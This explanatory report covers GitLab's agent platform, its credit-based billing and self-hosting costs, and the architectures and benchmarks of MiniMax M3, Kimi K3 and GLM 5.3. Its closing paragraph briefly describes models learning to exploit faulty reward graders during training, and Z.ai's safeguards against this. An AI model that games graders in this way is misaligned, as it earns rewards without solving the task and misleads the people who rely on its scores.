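# GitLab's hosted open-weight models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3 in the Duo Agent Platform

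## GitLab's agents and the models behind them

On 17 September 2026 GitLab, an American software company, added three Chinese AI models to its Duo Agent Platform: Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3. The platform runs AI agents that write, review and repair code for GitLab's customers. All three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. GitLab (2026) said that customers would get up to four times more calls per GitLab Credit from them than from some comparable "frontier" models, its term for closed models such as Claude and GPT that it already offered. A call is a single request to a model, and a GitLab Credit is the unit in which GitLab charges for usage, with a list price of $1. The claim is therefore about the price of a call, and the cost of a piece of work also depends on what each call does and how many calls the work takes.

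Teams use GitLab's main product to store their code and prepare it for release. To change the code, a developer opens a merge request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before it becomes part of the program. Changes start a pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that build and test the program and may also release it. Each job produces a log of what happened. International Business Times' *GitLab Stock Rockets After Historic Quarter* describes GitLab as a single platform on which teams write, test, secure and deploy code. Some customers use GitLab.com and others install GitLab on their own servers. In its results of 1 December 2026, GitLab said that it had more than 70 million registered users and that about half of the Fortune 100 used it.

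The Duo Agent Platform puts AI agents into this process. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and repeats this until the task is done. In its announcement of 15 January 2026, the day of the platform's general release, GitLab said that developers spend only about 20% of their time writing code, so AI that speeds up the writing mostly lengthens the queue for review, security checks and bug fixes. The platform therefore covers those later stages too. It has a chat that can take actions as well as answer questions, and specialised agents for jobs such as planning or explaining security findings. It also has flows, which are preset sequences of agent steps for tasks such as reviewing a merge request or turning a written description of a feature into code. GitLab's *Flows* distinguishes the flows that GitLab supplies from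 those that customers build for their own routines.

### One failed pipeline, call by call

In an example from GitLab's *feat: add fix pipeline flow*, the code change that first added a flow for repairing pipelines, a job should save the current date to a file but fails because somebody typed `datte` instead of `date` in the script. The developer presses the "Fix pipeline with Duo" button, and GitLab starts a second pipeline solely to repair the first.

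A language model only takes in and returns text, so an agent needs ordinary software around the model to open files and run commands. *GitLab Duo Workflow* (Griffith, 2024), the design document for the service that runs the agents, describes how they work together. The service sends the task to the model, which returns a command. A separate program runs the command and passes the result to the service, which saves its progress and sends the result to the model to get the next step. This repeats until the model returns a message that the work is finished. In Griffith's diagram, the agent runs one command but calls the model twice, because the second call is needed to establish that no work remains.

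Here is how a short run on the misspelt date could go. The order can vary because the model picks each step only after the previous result comes in.

| Call | New text sent to the model | What the model returns | What ordinary software then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, instructions and a list of tools | A request for the failed job's log | Fetches the log |
| 2 | The log, with the error at `datte` | A request to read the pipeline's script | Opens the file |
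| 3 | The script | An edit that turns `datte` into `date` | Changes the file |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | A command that tests the corrected line | Runs the command |
| 5 | The output of the test | A request to propose the fix to the team | Posts the proposal |
| 6 | Confirmation of the posting | A short closing report | Ends the session |

The developer pressed one button and the platform made six calls. Nothing in the right-hand column involves a model. The same thing happens in the chat, where one message can set off several calls. (The vocabulary in GitLab's billing documentation is a trap here: "request" means a user's action in one passage and a single call to a model in the next.)

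GitLab limits the number of model calls in advance for some steps. *Flow Registry Framework v1*, its manual for people who build flows, describes steps that run one tool with predetermined inputs and need no model. In other steps, a model gets a single round of tool use, plus up to three correction attempts by default. A full agent step has no such limit and runs until the model produces a final answer. The manual warns that an agent will loop if its instructions don't include a stopping condition. A failed test in the fourth call above would have led to another edit and another test, while a model that requests several tools in one reply needs fewer calls. Two models can therefore make the same repair with quite different numbers of calls.

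GitLab's sales page *Top 5 use cases and ROI* models a large customer with 8,885 failed pipelines a month and budgets 1,768 credits for 266 repairs, or about 6.6 credits each. At two calls per credit, the September rate for GitLab's default model, that is roughly 13 calls per repair. This planning assumption is weak evidence, but it suggests that the six-call run above is on the short side. Credit use varies between runs. When GitLab prepared an improved version of the flow in 2026, customers were running about 4,000 sessions a month. GitLab's *Rollout Fix Pipeline Next* required the new version to use no more credits than the old one, not just on average but separately for runs with low, middling and very high credit use, up to the 99th percentile.

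According to GitLab's *Fix CI/CD Pipeline Flow*, the flow proposes a fix to the developer as suggested edits in the existing merge request where it can. It opens a new merge request if the fix touches other files or if the pipeline had no merge request. Sometimes the flow attempts no fix and leaves a comment describing the failure, for example because the problem is security-sensitive and a person should look at it. Testing is also limited because the flow runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system, where it cannot always verify that software packages install correctly.

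### Tokens and context windows

The calls in the table differ in size, which is usually measured in tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes as a unit. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses about 4.1 characters per token for the text that such agents produce. At that ratio, the 16-character file name `current_date.txt` is about four tokens long. Companies that run models mostly charge by the token, but GitLab charges for most agent work by the call.

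The table lists only what is new in each call, so the later calls are larger than they look. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software must resend the earlier conversation each time, including every file and log the agent has already opened. GitLab's flow reads up to the last 150 KiB of a job's log, so it can miss an error that came early. A log of that size is roughly 37,000 tokens. In the six-call run, it would be sent with the second call and again with each of the remaining four, so correcting one letter would require the model to process about 187,000 tokens of log.

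That is an extreme case for a one-letter mistake, but the pattern holds for coding agents generally. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that input text drove the cost much more than output text. The agents used about a thousand times more tokens than a model uses to answer a question about code or chat about it. Hosts reduce the bill through caching, where they store the processed form of text already sent to a model and charge less when it is sent again. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching lowers the price of the repeated text but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

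The whole conversation, along with the instructions, has to fit inside the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. For several GPT models, GitLab charges more per call above 272,000 tokens, a threshold that seven logs of the maximum size would nearly reach. Fixing a typing error will never come close to filling the window, but an agent that spends hours reworking a large program may well fill it. The software must then shorten the conversation, at the risk of dropping something the agent still needs. A large context window is therefore worth paying for on long tasks, but it is of little use for a quick repair.

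### Open-weight and closed models

Everything described so far works with any capable language model. An administrator can swap models in a settings menu without changing the software around them. In mid-November 2026, GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models* listed 46 models, and all but four were closed.

A model consists mainly of its parameters, also called weights, which are an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer's own service or a company the developer has authorised. For example, Anthropic develops Claude Sonnet 5.5, GitLab's default for most agent features in November, and GitLab obtains it through a Google platform.

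The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model without sending any tokens to the developer. Some of GitLab's customers were already doing this with earlier members of the three families. In May 2026, GitLab (2026) added support for running GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 on customers' own machines. A licence can still restrict what others do with an open-weight model, and the developer may not have disclosed the training data or anything else about how it made the model.

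The weights of the largest open models take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an office computer can hold in memory. These models are often made affordable to run by a design called mixture of experts, in which the model contains many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Kaviani reports in *MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 are now in Kiro* that one of MiniMax's earlier models uses 10 billion parameters at a time, a small part of its total. The machine still has to hold all the sub-networks in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but the amount of calculation per token depends only on the few in use. This favours a host with many customers, because thousands of users can share the cost of the memory. A single team running the model for itself pays for all of it, including the nights when it sits idle.

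Companies can therefore make a business of hosting other people's models. A host pays for chips, electricity and staff, and for a licence if the terms require one, but it does not have to recover the cost of training. Since rivals can download the same weights, a host that charges far more than its running costs risks losing customers to another seller of the same model. Developers of closed models also face competition from other models, but nobody can sell Claude for less than Anthropic does without Anthropic's agreement.

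GitLab is one of several companies to build on this. Amazon's coding tool Kiro also offers Chinese open-weight models, and Kiro's *DeepSeek, MiniMax, and Qwen now available as open weight model options* put the charge for MiniMax 2.1 at 0.15 times the tool's standard credit rate, with the model running in Virginia. (Kiro's credits and GitLab's are different units, so the figure allows no direct comparison.)

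Competition among hosts affects GitLab's customers only indirectly, though, because GitLab chooses the host and decides how many calls a credit buys. It uses an outside company, Fireworks AI, for all three models. Open weights do not guarantee low rates. In September, a call to Kimi K3 cost slightly more than a call to GitLab's default closed model.

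## January to May 2026: credits, and open-weight models on customers' own machines

GitLab sold its earlier AI add-ons, Duo Pro and Duo Enterprise, by the seat, so a customer paid a fixed price for each named user. When the Duo Agent Platform went on general release in January 2026, the company charged for use instead, through credits. GitLab (2026) complained that seats had split engineering teams into AI "haves" and "have-nots", since customers bought them for a few heavy users and left out everyone who wanted an agent only occasionally. Seats also suit agents badly because an event in the code can start a flow without a person triggering it, which makes it hard to say whose seat the flow should count against.

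GitLab probably had a third reason, which it did not mention. It pays its suppliers for the models, so at a fixed price per seat, a developer who ran agents all day could cost it more than the seat brought in. Charging by use passes that risk to the customer, and nobody knows in advance how many calls an agent will make. By April, GitLab (2026) had written that one of the greatest barriers to wider use of AI "isn't skepticism about the technology. It's uncertainty about managing spend."

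### How customers pay

Each user first spends the credits included with the subscription. In 2026, these were worth $12 a month per user on GitLab's Premium tier and $24 on the more expensive Ultimate tier. GitLab offered them as a promotion that it could change at its discretion. Users cannot transfer these credits to anyone else, and unused credits expire at the end of each month.

After that, according to GitLab's documentation from early 2026, the user draws on the commitment pool, if the customer has bought one. The pool is a shared monthly supply of credits that the customer orders for at least a year and pays for up front, with a volume discount. The customer can enlarge the pool at any time but shrink it only at renewal, and unused credits also expire each month. When the pool is empty, GitLab charges the full $1 for each on-demand credit and bills monthly. Buying a pool counts as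 agreeing to on-demand charges. A customer that has never agreed to them can no longer use the agents once its other credits run out.

GitLab's description of credits as "pooled across your entire organization" applies to the commitment pool but not to the included credits, and this difference can cost customers money.

How fast the credits go depends mainly on the model. These are some of GitLab's rates from early 2026, with the price of a call at $1 per credit:

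| Model | Calls per credit | Price per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0 | 12.5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (default for chat) | 6.7 | 15 cents |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 | 30 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 40 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 200,000 tokens | 2.0 | 50 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6, up to 200,000 tokens | 1.2 | 83 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, above 200,000 tokens | 1.1 | 91 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6, above 200,000 tokens | 0.7 | $1.43 |
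| GPT-5.1 Codex | 0.6 | $1.67 |

(GitLab's introduction to credits promised 20 calls per credit for GPT-5 mini. Its GitLab documentation from the time of the launch already had 8, and so do the later price lists.)

Below 200,000 tokens, the length of a call doesn't affect its price. A 500-token question to Claude Sonnet costs 50 cents, the same as a call with 190,000 tokens of code and logs. An agent that works in many small steps therefore costs more than one that makes a few long calls, even if it handles less text.

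GitLab charges a flat rate per run for some features, regardless of the number of calls, so switching to a cheaper model doesn't reduce what the customer pays for them. Code Suggestions, which proposes code while a developer types, costs 2 cents per run. In March, GitLab set a flat price of 25 cents for an automated code review, however large the change. InfoQ's *GitLab Adds Flat-Rate Code Reviews, Free-Tier AI Access, and Spending Caps* (2026) reports that GitLab said competing reviews cost $15 to $25 each and argued that at 25 cents a team has little reason to skip small changes. The comparison is GitLab's own, and InfoQ noted that GitLab had published no figures on how many customers used the flat-rate reviews. By November, the flat-rate list also included a check for false alarms in security scans, at $1, and an automatic repair of a security flaw, at $4.

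GitLab also began charging credits for Code Suggestions, which Premium and Ultimate subscriptions had previously included. The change took effect with GitLab 19.0 in May, according to GitLab's *19.0 Release Post Item*.

Under the November version of GitLab's billing documentation, if a flow on GitLab.com uses a GitLab-managed model and stops before it finishes, GitLab deducts no credits, even for calls the flow has already made. The rule doesn't cover a flow that finishes but proposes a useless repair.

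### A month's bill for five developers

Suppose a company has five developers on the Premium tier in April 2026 and has committed to a pool of 20 credits a month. Their usage is invented: one developer relies heavily on agents and the other four use them occasionally. Each pipeline repair takes six calls to Claude Sonnet, as in the example of the misspelt date, and chat runs on Claude Haiku.

| Work in the month | Price in credits | Heavy user | Each of the other four |
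|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline repairs | 3 per repair | 10 repairs: 30 | 1 repair: 3 |
| Code reviews | 0.25 per review | 40 reviews: 10 | 8 reviews: 2 |
| Chat | 0.15 per call | 67 calls: 10 | 20 calls: 3 |
| Total | | 50 | 8 |

The four occasional users stay within their 12 included credits and add nothing to the bill. The heavy user uses 12 included credits, all 20 in the pool, and 18 on demand. On top of its subscriptions, the company pays $20 for the pool, before any discount, and $18 for the on-demand credits at full price, a total of $38 for the month. If the developers could share all their credits, the team's usage of 82 credits would exceed its supply by two, and the on-demand charge would be $2. Because they can't share their included credits, 16 of those expire unused.

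If the repairs are harder and take 13 calls each, the figure that GitLab's own sales planning implies, the occasional users still just fit within their included credits, at 11.5 each. The heavy user's total rises to 85 credits, and the company's bill goes from $38 to $73, even though nobody runs more repairs than before.

(This sum charges each flow to the person who started it. By November, GitLab was charging many flows to the customer's account as a whole, where included credits don't apply.)

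### Spending caps

At launch, a customer worried about such a month could turn agents off for particular teams. GitLab also sent emails when usage reached 50%, 80% and 100% of the commitment, but customers could not set a usage limit. GitLab's public tracker included a proposal for hard limits per user and per organisation to protect customers from "runaway costs".

Both caps came with GitLab 18.11 in April. One limits the on-demand credits of the whole subscription. When usage reaches it, GitLab suspends the agents for every user until the next month or until somebody raises the cap. The other limits one person's use of credits from all sources, and GitLab suspends only that person when they reach it. In the harder month above, a subscription cap of 20 on-demand credits would have kept the bill to about $40, but all five developers would have lost their agents when the heavy user reached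 it, even though four of them still had included credits left. With a personal cap of 40 credits on the heavy user, the bill would have been $28 and the other four would have kept their agents.

GitLab updates its usage data periodically, so some calls may still go through after a customer reaches its cap and before the suspension takes effect. A bug report to GitLab described how setting the cap to zero to avoid on-demand charges also blocked credits that the customer had already bought. InfoQ found reactions to the pricing mixed. One consultancy welcomed the caps, while a user on Reddit reported a GitLab salesperson's account that the seat licences were being phased out, which led to concern about existing contracts. A cap limits the total bill, but it does not make the cost of a given repair easier to predict.

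### Models on the customer's side of the wall

Some organisations could not use GitLab's models because law or company policy forbids them to send source code to an outside AI provider. These are usually banks, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A few work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. These organisations all have to run the model on their own machines.

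GitLab first offered a self-hosted Agent Platform in January, with version 18.8. It was available only to customers with an offline licence, who paid by the seat, presumably because GitLab cannot count calls from an installation that never contacts it. Version 18.9, released on 19 February, extended the platform to customers with an online licence, who paid in credits. According to the release notes (GitLab, 2026), administrators could also connect Claude or GPT models through their own accounts with Amazon or Microsoft, so "self-hosted" in GitLab's price list does not always mean that the model runs on the customer's own machines.

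The same version let customers bring models that GitLab had not tested. They connect them through the AI Gateway, the software that passes requests between GitLab and a model. GitLab's *Agentic AI, enterprise control* (2026) states that the customer is responsible for the model's compatibility, performance and risks.

For any self-hosted model, large or small, GitLab charged one credit for eight calls, or 12.5 cents a call. The customer pays for the computing separately, so this fee buys only the rest of the platform. It is a curious price. GitLab also charged 12.5 cents for a call to GPT-5 mini, and in that case it supplied the model as well. The treatment of failures was harsher too, at least in the November documentation. On self-hosted models, GitLab counts a call when it starts, so the customer pays even if the model returns an error, and a flat-rate run that fails costs the full amount.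 Retries after an overload or a server error are free. (By then GitLab was giving some relief on flat rates, with a 20% discount for self-hosted models, or five code reviews per credit instead of four.)

Open-weight models were the only option for air-gapped customers, and GitLab admitted that the choice had been poor. With version 19.0 on 21 May, GitLab (2026) added Devstral 2 123B, from the French company Mistral, and three Chinese models, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. GitLab's engineers had tested candidates on using tools over several steps, following instructions, writing code and reasoning about large changes across many files, and chose those that performed "reliably enough to power real agentic workflows". The announcement gives no scores, so the selection is hard to judge from outside. For an earlier candidate, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B, GitLab's *GPT OSS for DAP*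 describes two planned tests: SWE-bench, a public collection of real software problems, and a trial in which the model turns a written request into a merge request. GitLab later gave that model its lowest rating for agent work, even though it was in the catalogue.

The ratings also qualify the May announcement. In the 19.0 version of GitLab's *Models and hardware requirements*, Devstral 2 and GLM-5.1 have "full functionality" on the Agent Platform, meaning they can probably do the work without loss of quality. Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have only "partial functionality", with possible "compromises or limitations", so "reliably enough" evidently did not require full support. GitLab's release notes name only the two models with full functionality and group the rest under "others".

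GitLab gave all four a lower rating for code suggestions, which complete and generate code as a developer types. It rated them "limited", meaning unsuitable and without support. By July, GitLab's updated *Models and hardware requirements* rated Devstral 2 fully functional for code suggestions, but still rated the Chinese models "limited". A customer that installed GLM-5.1 for its agents therefore needed a second model for code suggestions. GitLab allowed a different model for each feature, and customers with an online licence could mix their own models with GitLab's.

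### Eight graphics processors

To run these models, GitLab recommends vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model's weights onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests from many users at once. The software is free, but customers have to pay for the GPUs. The announcement referred readers to the documentation for each model's hardware requirements, but the table there had no entry for any of the four new models. It ended with Mixtral 8x22B, an older Mistral model that needs eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and 526 GB of GPU memory.

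vLLM's developers publish their own requirements. vLLM's *GLM 5.1* calls for eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 GB of memory each, to run a version of the model compressed to eight bits per parameter. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* also specifies eight H200s, for a version compressed to four bits per parameter. At that size, the parameters alone take up 500 GB. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, puts the memory needed in practice at about 640 GB, out of the 1,128 GB in a machine with eight H200s.

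A customer can rent such a machine and keep it inside its own private cloud network, a setup GitLab supports. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, advertised the H200 at $2.60 an hour. Eight cost $20.80 an hour, or about $15,200 for a month of continuous running, not counting the staff who maintain the machine.

Whether renting the machine saves money depends on which of the models GitLab offers it replaces. If it replaces Claude Sonnet at 50 cents a call, the customer still owes GitLab 12.5 cents, so each call saves 37.5 cents and it takes about 40,500 calls a month to cover the rent. The five developers in the example made 231, not counting code reviews. If the machine replaces Claude Haiku, the customer needs more than 600,000 calls a month to break even, and replacing GPT-5 mini never covers the rent. Turning the machine off at night would lower these thresholds, and a company with thousands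 of developers might easily reach the first one. For most others, self-hosting cost considerably more than using the models GitLab offers, but gave them control over where their code went.

Customers without such a machine gained little from GitLab 19.0. Self-hosting required the customer's own GitLab installation, so GitLab.com users could not do it. A customer with its own installation could in principle connect the gateway to an outside company that hosted GLM or Kimi, since GitLab accepted any model with an OpenAI-compatible interface. The customer would then have to vet the host itself and pay it on top of GitLab's 12.5 cents a call, and could expect no technical support from GitLab for a model or platform outside the supported list. GitLab also supplied models by the call, which required no rented hardware, but these did not yet include GLM, Kimi or MiniMax.

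## June to August 2026: the three models are released

The Chinese models that GitLab added in May soon had successors. MiniMax released M3 in June, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August. All three are mixture-of-experts models with context windows of about a million tokens, and their developers promoted them for long coding jobs done by agents. They differ greatly in size, price, and how well they handle tasks other than coding.

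A window of a million tokens is expensive because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the text before it. For every token, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. It compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. Many attention heads do this side by side in every layer. A text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons, and a text of a million tokens takes about half a trillion per head. The keys and values also have to stay in memory while the model works. (They are most of what a host stores when it caches a conversation.)

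### MiniMax M3

Shanghai-based MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June. The weights followed within days. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* dates the download page to 2 June, while NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* gives 7 June for the release there. The model has about 428 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images and video, and returns text. MiniMax called it the first open-weight model to combine strong coding, a million-token window, and image and video input.

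The new technical idea is MiniMax Sparse Attention, in which the model reads only a small part of a long text closely. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, split the work between an index, which finds promising passages, and a main stage, which reads them. For each token the model processes, the steps are:

1. The index gives every earlier token a cheap relevance score.
2. It divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its best token.
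3. It keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
4. The main stage applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them, and skips the rest.

Each block takes the score of its best token, so a single good match deep in a pipeline log, such as the misspelt `datte`, can be enough for the model to select the whole block. The model selects blocks again for each token, and separately for each group of attention heads, so one group may attend to a passage that another skips.

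Ordinary training can't teach the index which blocks to pick, because a small change in a block's score usually doesn't change whether it is picked. Lai and colleagues therefore trained the index to match the main stage's attention pattern. During a short warm-up, the main stage attended to every block, so the index could learn from a complete pattern before the main stage began using its choices.

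They then compared the method with standard attention in a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on three trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well on benchmarks, and at a million tokens the sparse version needed 28.4 times less computation for attention. By the paper's formula for computation, closely reading 2,048 tokens takes only about 1/250 of the computation of reading a million, but the index still has to scan all million, and this scan accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining computation. The reduction therefore levels off at about 32-fold for longer texts and is smaller for shorter ones. At 37,000 tokens, the length of the longest log that GitLab's repair flow reads, the formula gives a reduction of about sevenfold.

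According to MiniMax's launch post, M3 needs one twentieth as much computation per token at a million tokens as the company's previous model. This figure appears to cover the whole model, not just attention, and it compares two different models, so it can't be used to check the 28.4 figure. The one-twentieth figure also applies only at extreme length. An earlier MiniMax model used 10 billion parameters per token and M3 uses 23 billion, so M3 should need more computation than that model on a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

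The speed figures vary in the same way. MiniMax reported that M3 processes input more than nine times as fast as its predecessor at a million tokens and generates output more than 15 times as fast. In the controlled comparison, Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times for input and 7.6 times for output. Input speed matters more for agents because their inputs are long.

MiniMax tested M3 itself and reported scores of 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real codebase from a description, and 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent has to complete tasks by typing commands. Both benchmarks check the results by running tests. MiniMax also reported 34.8% on SWE-fficiency, which covers making existing programs run faster, 28.8% on a hard version of KernelBench, which covers writing fast routines for graphics processors, and 74.2% on MCP Atlas,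 which covers using outside tools.

The company described these results as approaching those of the leading closed models, which somewhat overstates M3's performance, at least for work in a terminal. Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available in June, scores 84.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a comparison Moonshot later published, almost 19 points more than M3.

MiniMax fairly objects that most such benchmarks test a single task without further input from the user, while real developers clarify what they want, change their minds and switch tasks halfway through a session. MiniMax built a simulator of this behaviour and used it to train and test M3. This is closer to how people use GitLab's chat, but not to how a flow runs when a pipeline failure starts it automatically.

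The most useful independent source is Artificial Analysis, a testing company that runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave M3 a score of 44, tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the highest among open-weight models and 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. Half of the index came from three tests of agent work: producing professional documents, completing tasks in a terminal and handling requests in a simulated bank. Only about a quarter covered coding. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 22 June, then took the lead among open-weight models with a score of 51.

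### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July through its own services and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, most layers have 896 experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. Each token uses 104 billion parameters in total, more than four times as many as in M3. The context window is 1,048,576 tokens. The specification lists text and images as inputs, and Moonshot also tested the model on video.

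Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights compressed to four bits per parameter, but even then they take up about 1.4 terabytes. A machine with eight H200 processors, which could run K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, has only 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. A customer with such a machine would have to buy or rent more hardware to run K3. M3 and GLM 5.3 would both still fit on the eight-processor machine at eight bits per parameter.

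Most of K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot introduced in an earlier paper, *Kimi Linear*. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that each attention head in these layers keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is, instead of a growing list of keys and values. When a new token arrives, the head first fades the table's contents a little, some parts faster than others. It then looks up what the table holds under the token's key, compares this with the token's value, and writes in a correction based on the difference (the "delta" in the name). Finally, it reads from the table with the token's query to produce its output.

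The correction step lets new information replace old information under the same key, whereas a simpler design would add the new to the old. Loosely speaking, if an agent changes a setting from 3 to 5, the table can overwrite the 3. Each token takes the same amount of computation whether it is the hundredth or the millionth, so doubling the length of a text doubles the computation rather than quadrupling it.

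But 16,384 numbers can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so K3 keeps full attention, which covers the whole text, in 24 of its 93 layers, or roughly every fourth layer. These layers store the keys and values in compressed form. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) analyzes the published configuration and puts the storage for a million tokens at 22.9 GiB, about a thirteenth of what the older and far smaller Llama 3.1 70B would need. If all 93 layers worked this way, K3 would need almost four times as much. M3 instead keeps the whole text in memory and reduces computation by attending to only selected parts of it.

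Attention Residuals, the other new design in K3, change how layers pass on their results. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on, so by the ninetieth layer an early result is one of many terms in a long sum. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an explanation published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that each layer in K3 instead draws selectively on earlier layers. A late layer can give more weight to an early layer whose output is useful to it.

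Moonshot says that K3 improves about 2.5 times as much as Kimi K2 did for the same amount of training computation. That figure is the combined effect of both designs, the larger pool of experts and better training data. The gain is in training, so it doesn't directly benefit a company that only runs the finished model.

Moonshot charged more for K3 than is typical for an open-weight model. The price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on cached input. Kimi K2.6 had cost $4 per million output tokens.

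K3 also reasons before every answer, at one of three effort levels. Moonshot trained it with its earlier reasoning included in the input, so the software that calls it must resend that reasoning along with the files and logs. This makes the later calls in an agent's run even longer.

Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Its own tests showed the same, though the gaps in coding were small. On DeepSWE, a set of demanding software-engineering tasks, K3 scored 67.5%, against 70.0% for Fable 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 88.3%, 22 points above MiniMax's figure for M3. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42.0% to 35.0% on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs. However, Moonshot disclosed that Fable 5 hit a fallback on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score.

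Moonshot ran most of the coding tests in Kimi Code, its own agent program, and says that K3 works best there. GitLab's customers use K3 in GitLab's software instead, but two results suggest that this need not hurt performance much. K3 scored 67.3% on the official DeepSWE leaderboard with a different and much simpler agent program, and on Moonshot's in-house test it did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7%) than in Kimi Code (72.9%).

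K3's independent results were mostly good. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on 17 July, third among all models and comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In GDPval-AA, the company's test of professional tasks, judges compare pairs of finished documents, and the results are converted into chess-style ratings, with human performance set at 1,000. K3 scored 1,668, up from 1,190 for K2.6.

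The blemish was the hallucination rate, which rose from 39% for K2.6 to 51% for K3. This sounds as if half of K3's answers were wrong, but the rate has a narrower meaning. It comes from a test of factual knowledge in which the model may decline to answer. Of the questions that the model fails to get right, the hallucination rate is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. K3 also answered more questions correctly than K2.6, 46% against 33%. Out of 100 questions, the figures work out as follows:

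| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 |

K3 therefore gave hardly any more wrong answers than its predecessor. It answered more questions correctly, but it was less likely to decline the ones it couldn't answer. This trade helps its score on the index, because accuracy has twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations. For a coding agent, the harm is probably limited as long as there are tests to run, because an invented function name will make the program fail. A developer who asks the chat why a piece of code exists can't check the answer by running tests.

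### GLM 5.3

Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, a Hong Kong-listed company with close ties to Tsinghua University. It announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August, as Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported. At first only subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model. The company promised to release the weights two weeks later, after safety tests prompted by the model's skill at attacking software. The download page dates from 25 August.

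Sources give the model's size as either 744 billion or 753 billion parameters. The published files contain 753,329,940,480, according to the record for *GLM-5.3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The smaller number, according to SemiAnalysis, is Z.ai's headline figure for GLM-5, the February model from which this one descends. The difference is about the size of one of the model's layers, so it may depend on whether sources count an auxiliary layer that Z.ai ships with the weights. The model uses about 40 billion parameters for each token.

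GLM 5.3 has a million-token context window but accepts only text. If a user attaches an image, the model's input template replaces it with a note that the model can't process images. This matters when a developer attaches a screenshot to report a fault in a web page, but hardly matters for a failed pipeline, which produces a text log.

Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM 5.3, less than half of Moonshot's input price for K3 and less than a third of its output price. Their prices for cached input were closer, at 26 cents per million tokens for GLM 5.3 and 30 cents for K3. Because much of an agent's input is repeated text, the difference in its token bill can be smaller than it would be at the uncached prices.

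M3 and K3 are new designs. GLM 5.3 has the same architecture and base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to post-training. Developers usually train a language model in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for GLM-5, gives the size of that model's collection as 27 trillion tokens, with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. Post-training then teaches the base model to do useful work. This had traditionally been much the smaller phase, but Z.ai expanded it substantially for GLM 5.3.

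*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning. The company gives the model a task in an environment, a simulated workplace with files and tools. A grader scores the model's attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. In one task, the model gets a machine-learning engineer's workspace and has to find out why a training program has slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output hasn't got worse.

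Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build some of them. A model trained against a faulty grader learns to exploit the fault. For each task, a grading agent first checked that a solution was possible. Z.ai kept its reference solution hidden while building each grader, and accepted the grader only if it passed a correct solution and failed a task left untouched or unfinished. The company also looked for ways the model earned rewards without solving the task, and tried to block them.

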